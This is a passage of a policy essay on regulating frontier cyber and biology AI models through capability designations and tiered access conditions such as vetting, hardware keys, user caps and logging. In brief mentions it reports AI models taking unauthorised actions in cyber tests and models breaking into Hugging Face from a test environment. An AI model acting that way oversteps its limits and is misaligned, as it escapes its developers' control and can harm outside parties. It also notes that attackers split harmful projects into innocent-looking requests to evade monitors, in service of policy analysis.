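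Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could replace such letters with a published export control once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Such a control would be much closer to a designation. Lutnick's letter named both products, so he didn't have to choose between the public and vetted versions, but a general control would have to specify whether developers should measure those features with the safeguards on or off.

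## One designation with separate conditions for each tier

Lutnick's letters set terms for particular customers but gave the model no lasting status. A law could do both. A regulator would give a model one designation based on its capabilities, and the developer would have separate duties for each access tier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would share a designation, but Mythos customers would face identity checks and limits on use that Fable users would not.

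Under this design, neither the public version nor the most permissive one determines the model's status. Regulators still face a milder form of the choice between them when they decide how strict each tier's conditions should be.

### Which duties belong to the model

A duty belongs to the model if it would still make sense after the developer closed the access tier. If OpenAI ended Daybreak tomorrow, the weights of its cyber models would still be on its servers, where someone could steal them, so the duty to protect them belongs to the model. So does the duty to find out what the model can do. Identity checks on penetration testers, by contrast, would have no purpose once the testers lost access.

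Testing and incident reporting have to be split between the model and its access tiers. A developer can measure the model's capabilities once, with no safeguards on, but it has to test the filters separately in every tier that has its own settings. If an approved customer attacks a bank, the incident report should name the tier, because that tier's vetting failed. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, no customer was involved, so the report would concern the model.

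A retrained copy has its own weights and needs its own protection and capability test, even if it shares a designation with the original. OpenAI already does roughly this. Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, it tested the model separately against its internal risk thresholds and rated it High for cybersecurity but below Critical, the same rating as Sol.

In the EU, most of the duties that follow classification apply to the model as a whole. The provider decides who gets which version, as long as it can justify the risk. The combined design would add detailed rules for each tier. So far, developers have written such rules themselves.

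### The conditions developers already impose

A useful condition lowers at least one term in the expected-harm formula, such as the number of users, the share who are malicious or the chance of a leak. Each condition below has some counterpart in OpenAI's or Anthropic's current rules, but the last two columns are proposals.

| Condition | What it reduces | How a regulator could check it | What would make it binding |
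|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and business checks | Malicious share of users | Re-examine a sample of approvals | Minimum checks in law, with fines for skipping them |
| Approved purposes | Malicious share, harm per success | Compare logged work with the application | Penalties for false statements by applicants |
| Hardware keys, single sign-on, approved network addresses | Chance of a leak | Inspect server settings and login records | A duty on the developer to refuse other logins |
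| Cap on users | Number of users | Count active accounts | A limit in the tier's legal conditions |
| Internal use only | Access by people nobody vetted | Look for traffic that suggests resale, then audit | A ban that applies to customers as well as developers |
| Logging | Time before anyone notices misuse | Ask for the records of a past session | A minimum retention period |
| Incident reports | Repeat incidents | Compare reports with account suspensions | A deadline for telling the regulator |
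| Sandboxes and human review | Accidents | Inspect the customer's set-up | A requirement in place of today's advice |
| Withdrawal of access | Time an abuser stays in | Try a suspended account | Grounds and deadlines in law |

Conditions on logging in are the easiest to verify. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key, which holds a credential that nobody can copy to another device. When the user registers the key, it sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can confirm that it is an acceptable type without relying on the user's word. Someone who later removes the key can lose approval and has to verify their identity again. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires single sign-on, so employees use one login that the employer controls wherever they use Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber also has a list of approved network addresses, so a stolen credential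 alone should not work from an address outside the list.

These measures may matter more than better vetting. In the earlier example with invented figures, leaks caused an average of 2.25 harmful successes a year and approved users caused 0.18, a total of 2.43. Stricter logins that made leaks ten times rarer would reduce the total to about 0.41, while better vetting that made malicious applicants ten times rarer would reduce it only to about 2.27. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the Discord group that reached Mythos Preview used a contractor's login, so background checks on Anthropic's customers would not have stopped it.

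Other conditions depend on what customers say about themselves. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they do background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. Software can check some of its requirements. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, administrators can see which requirement a workspace fails, and a workspace stays inactive until it meets them all. But a web console cannot verify that an employer checked someone's criminal record. A regulator would need to ask for the files, at least from a random sample of customers.

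User caps are simple to enforce because the developer's system can count users. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier allows up to 25 users per organisation, including administrators. An organisation that exceeds the cap in the console loses the program in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Only members of the team named in the application can join. Such a cap limits the number of users at each customer but not the number of customers.

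Rules on onward supply are harder to check. OpenAI defines internal use as work by the customer's own authorised team, which excludes security services sold to others. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service. It accepts applications for managed services, where the customer's staff run the model and check the finished work before a client sees it, and for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let clients prompt the model are not yet eligible. A developer may notice one account handling requests from hundreds of unrelated businesses, but it is much less likely to notice an employee copying a single working exploit into an email.

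The biology terms add conditions suited to institutions. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may do only the kinds of work in its approved application. It must also name someone responsible for insider threats, review staff access periodically and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors the company considers before granting access. A regulator could check most of this from documents. However, the terms do not require the customer or OpenAI to report suspected misuse to a government.

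Current safeguards are weakest against accidents. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, about one run in twelve. Vetting and hardware keys do nothing to prevent such actions. Running the model in a sealed environment would help, as would automated or human review of risky actions before they happen. In August OpenAI recommended that Daybreak customers use sandboxes and "strongly" encouraged an automatic review mode, but required neither. If lawmakers could make only one piece of current advice mandatory, this would be a good candidate.

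Customers owe even the firm requirements only to the developer. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion when it sees a violation, and OpenAI can change its biology terms by posting a new version. Either company could presumably waive a condition for a valuable customer. The June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not change this. It sets up a voluntary framework and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation could still turn the framework into a standard that companies feel obliged to meet. That would put pressure on developers, but it would not give a regulator the right to inspect anything.

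A statute should put the main duty on the developer, which controls the servers and can refuse service. Customers would need fewer duties, mainly to tell the truth in their applications and not to share their access.

### Two alternatives and their precedents

A legislature could instead give each version its own designation. The public version might then have no special status, while the cyber version had several extra duties. The legislature could also give the model a light status at first and require the developer to notify the regulator and retest whenever a vetted tier passes a set size or gains a capability. American law has a precedent for each approach, in its rules on drugs and on dangerous pathogens.

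Gamma-hydroxybutyric acid, or GHB, is a sedative that criminals have used to incapacitate victims and that doctors prescribe for narcolepsy. Section 1308.11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations puts GHB in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, but Section 1308.13 puts approved medicines containing it in Schedule III, where the rules are lighter.

If GHB is the precedent for designating Fable and Mythos separately, the lighter status goes to the version with restricted access. The approved medicine, which is not a weakened form of GHB, has a lighter status because the Food and Drug Administration has approved it for a medical use, and patients can get it only through a restricted program with certified prescribers and pharmacies. By analogy, Mythos would have a lighter status when limited to vetted users than when sold openly. The precedent is closer to the actual-users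 reading of the least-restricted-tier rule than to a rule that gives a model a lighter designation for having filters.

Congress also limited the benefit of the lighter schedule. Under the federal trafficking statute (21 U.S.C. § 841), a person who illegally sells the approved medicine faces the same maximum penalties as a seller of Schedule I GHB. An AI law could copy this by punishing a customer who resells cyber access as severely as someone who gives the public a version with no safeguards. This tier-specific condition would work just as well under a single designation.

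The pathogen precedent comes from the select agent rules, which control who may hold organisms and toxins such as anthrax bacteria and ricin. Under section 73.3 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory can ask the health department to exclude a weakened strain if it supplies scientific evidence. The department may agree if the strain does not pose a severe threat to public health. The rules apply again if anyone later restores or increases the strain's virulence. The Sterne strain of anthrax, long used in livestock vaccines, is excluded because it lacks a set of genes the bacterium normally needs to cause severe disease.

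This is a good model for a duty to retest after a gain in capability, since the exclusion ends when the organism changes rather than on a review date. But the Sterne strain has lost something, while Fable's weights contain everything Mythos's do. Fable is more like an ordinary anthrax culture in a locked freezer, which the select agent rules still cover. A similar AI exclusion would suit a model that never learned virology, or perhaps a small model distilled from a larger one, but not a version whose only difference is a filter.

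The rest of the select agent rules are a better precedent for the combined design. An organism is listed because of what it can do, and the rules then set conditions for the people who work with it. Laboratories must register and accept inspections, staff need individual clearance, and transfers to other laboratories need prior authorisation.

### Three designs applied to one model

The table below uses the earlier example of a model with three tiers to show how the designs differ in practice. It keeps the invented scores and the limits of 9 for cyber risk and 5 for biology risk, and adds user numbers and a version without safeguards.

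| Version | Users at launch | Cyber risk | Biology risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tier | 40 million | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber tier | 6,000 | 8 | 1 |
| Biology tier | 400 | 2 | 6 |
| No safeguards, for testing only | None | 10 | 7 |

The regulator looks at the last row under the combined design and at each of the first three rows under separate designations. For the notification design, the example assumes that the public version sets the initial status and that the developer must notify the regulator and retest when a vetted tier passes 10,000 users or its risk score rises. Several events then affect the model over the course of a year.

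| Event | One designation with tier conditions | Separate designations | Notify and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: all three tiers open | The model gets the status, and each tier gets conditions | Only the biology version gets the status | No status |
| April: the cyber tier grows to 12,000 users | No change, unless the conditions include a cap | No change | The developer retests, and the score is still 8 |
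| July: the developer loosens the cyber filters, and the score rises to 9 | No change in status; stricter cyber conditions only if the regulator finds out | The cyber version also gets the status, once someone retests it | The developer retests, and the model gets the status |
| October: the developer closes the biology tier | The status stays, and the biology conditions end | Only the cyber version keeps the status | No change |

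The notification design works badly in January, because four hundred people have a version that scores 6 for biology against a limit of 5 and nothing has happened that would require a test. The legislature could fix this by counting the opening of a tier as a gain in capability. But the developer would then have to test every vetted version at launch, which would remove most of the grounds for calling the design light.

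Separate designations identify the biology version correctly but protect the weights poorly. In this example, all the tiers run on the same weights, so the developer has to guard them for as long as any version is designated. If it had closed the biology tier in May, before loosening the cyber filters, no remaining version would have reached a limit. The duty to guard the weights would have ended, although a thief could still have stolen a model that scores 10 and 7. If the cyber version were a retrained copy like GPT-5.6-Cyber, the developer would have no duty to guard that copy's weights until July.

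The combined design gives the model the right status all year, provided that capability is the right test. It also spares the 40 million public users identity checks, which apply only to the other two tiers. Its weakness appears in April and July, when the cyber tier doubles in size and becomes more permissive. Because the model already has its status, neither change prompts the regulator to review that tier again.

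Lawmakers could fill that gap by adding a notification duty to the combined design, without making it the whole system. If developers had to report each time a tier doubled in size, rather than when it passed a single threshold, they would have little reason to keep the tier below a particular size. Growth would lead to paperwork and a retest of the safeguards, but not to a new status. A tier that grew from 500 users to 64,000 would require seven reports.

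The capability trigger should also cover a new model in an existing tier. If it applied only to new tiers, a developer could replace a tier's model with a much more compliant one without setting off the trigger. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, was much more compliant than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

None of the three designs saves much testing. Separate designations need six scores here, one for each of three versions in each of two areas of risk. The combined design needs only two scores to set the status, but someone still has to check that each tier's filters and logins work.

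### Who does the vetting

Tier conditions work only if someone reliably checks that applicants meet them. Developers know their products and can monitor how customers use them, but they also profit from approvals and make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked those users to apply again. It does not say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. Developers should at least tell the regulator about such errors, since it could otherwise assume that every user in the tier had passed the checks.

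The select agent rules give the government a much larger role. The FBI checks each person who needs access, the health or agriculture department registers the laboratory, and the laboratory supervises the daily work. This is feasible partly because only a few hundred laboratories are registered. Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already taking longer than their two-week target. Government checks on everyone with Defense or Red Team Access would probably create a long queue, leaving hospitals and software companies without access while they wait.

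Outside accreditation is a possible middle course, and developers already use it. Anthropic accepts accreditation from industry and government schemes such as CREST and CHECK as evidence that a firm does genuine penetration testing. OpenAI sends organisations to an identity company, Persona, for business verification. A regulator could approve the accrediting bodies and publish the criteria. The developer would still need to monitor use, because an accredited firm can employ a malicious tester. Government officials would vet only the highest tier, where they already help Anthropic with vetting.

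### Favouritism and appeals

Involving officials creates a different problem, because access is valuable and officials can favour their friends. The June order lets the government and developers choose together which "trusted partners" get a powerful model early. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Ropes & Gray warns that selection could affect competition, since some companies would get the best models before their rivals. RUSI suggests that the developer could also gain procurement advantages from a close early-access relationship with the US government.

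The threshold for a "covered frontier model" is also secret. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests, and Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria will not go through the usual public comment. Secrecy serves a purpose here because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. Secrecy is much harder to justify for partner selection, which depends on facts such as whether an organisation runs a water system and can secure its accounts.

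A law could reduce favouritism by requiring published criteria, written reasons for refusals and an appeal to someone outside the company. At present, a rejected Daybreak applicant may be able to try again, but OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The companies could fairly object that detailed explanations would teach impostors how to pass. An appeal body could examine the checks in private, as courts can with confidential evidence, and tell the applicant only whether the company had applied its criteria correctly.

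The June order offers no such remedy. Its final section states that it creates no enforceable right against the government, so a hospital that officials left off a list could not sue under the order.

### Small and foreign defenders

Strict conditions favour large organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. OpenAI restricts its special life sciences program to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. A capable new company could fail to meet these conditions for reasons unrelated to danger.

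Some of these defenders don't need direct access. A rural hospital probably has no one on staff who can use an exploit-writing model safely, and it might do better with a managed service that scans its systems and sends a checked report. The June order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations working on open-source security. These measures address the complaint about hospitals better than the one about new testing firms, which want to sell such services themselves. Provisional approval with a low user cap and close monitoring would give those firms a way to get access.

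Foreign defenders have a stronger grievance. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only selected US organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working to expand access. Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions. Nationality is a poor guide to whether a power company in Denmark can secure its accounts. But distance makes enforcement harder, since an American regulator cannot easily inspect a Danish customer or punish it for reselling access. The two countries could address this by recognising each other's checks, if the Danish authority agreed to inspect on the American regulator's behalf.

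Excluding foreign defenders could also defeat the purpose of the conditions. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to push other countries towards open-weight ones, whose developers cannot enforce tier conditions.

### Privacy, cost and government clients

Logging vetted users' requests protects the public, but the logs can include a bank's source code or a laboratory's unpublished research. Anthropic's requirement to keep Mythos traffic for 30 days conflicts with some customers' duties to their clients. In August OpenAI proposed an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems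 look for suspicious patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of the alert but not the content.

GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero retention generally have to set up an additional safety process that examines requests together. This improves on OpenAI's earlier checks for zero-retention customers, which examined each interaction alone, because an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic is preparing something similar, with automated monitoring of data that customers store themselves. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

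Customer-held records also have a security advantage, because a central archive of cyber requests would contain thousands of unfixed flaws that a thief could exploit. But under OpenAI's system, the customer chooses whether to share content after an alert, and a guilty customer would have a strong reason to refuse. For the vetted tiers, a law could require customers to keep their records for a fixed period and produce them when a court or regulator orders it, and could let the developer withdraw access from anyone who cannot. The regulator could then investigate a particular alert without a central archive.

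Cost is less of an obstacle than it was under the as-if reading, where approving the first hospital could bring the full cost of designation. In the combined design the developer already bears that cost because of the model's capabilities. Opening a vetted tier adds only a fixed yearly cost k for running the checks and a cost v for each customer. With n customers who are each worth b a year, the tier pays if:

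- n × (b − v) > k

Suppose k is $300,000, v is $2,000 and b is $20,000 as before (all invented). The developer then needs 17 customers, compared with more than 250 in the earlier example. Customers also have costs, but a hardware key is cheap. Background checks and managed devices cost more, which is a reason to keep them for the higher tiers, as Anthropic does.

Government clients may refuse conditions that other customers accept. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to cover the company's losses if someone misuses their access and a third party makes a claim, but exempt government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. An intelligence agency might also refuse to name its users or let a company monitor its requests. Insisting on conditions can harm a developer. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons,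 the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

Conditions set by law would help a developer in that position, because an agency could not get better terms from a competitor. They would not help if the legislature exempted its own agencies, as legislatures often do. A workable compromise might let an agency keep its logs on its own network, where an inspector with security clearance could review them, while the developer confidentially told the regulator that the tier existed and roughly how many people used it. The inspector would need to be independent of the agency, because otherwise only the agency could discover its own misuse of the model.
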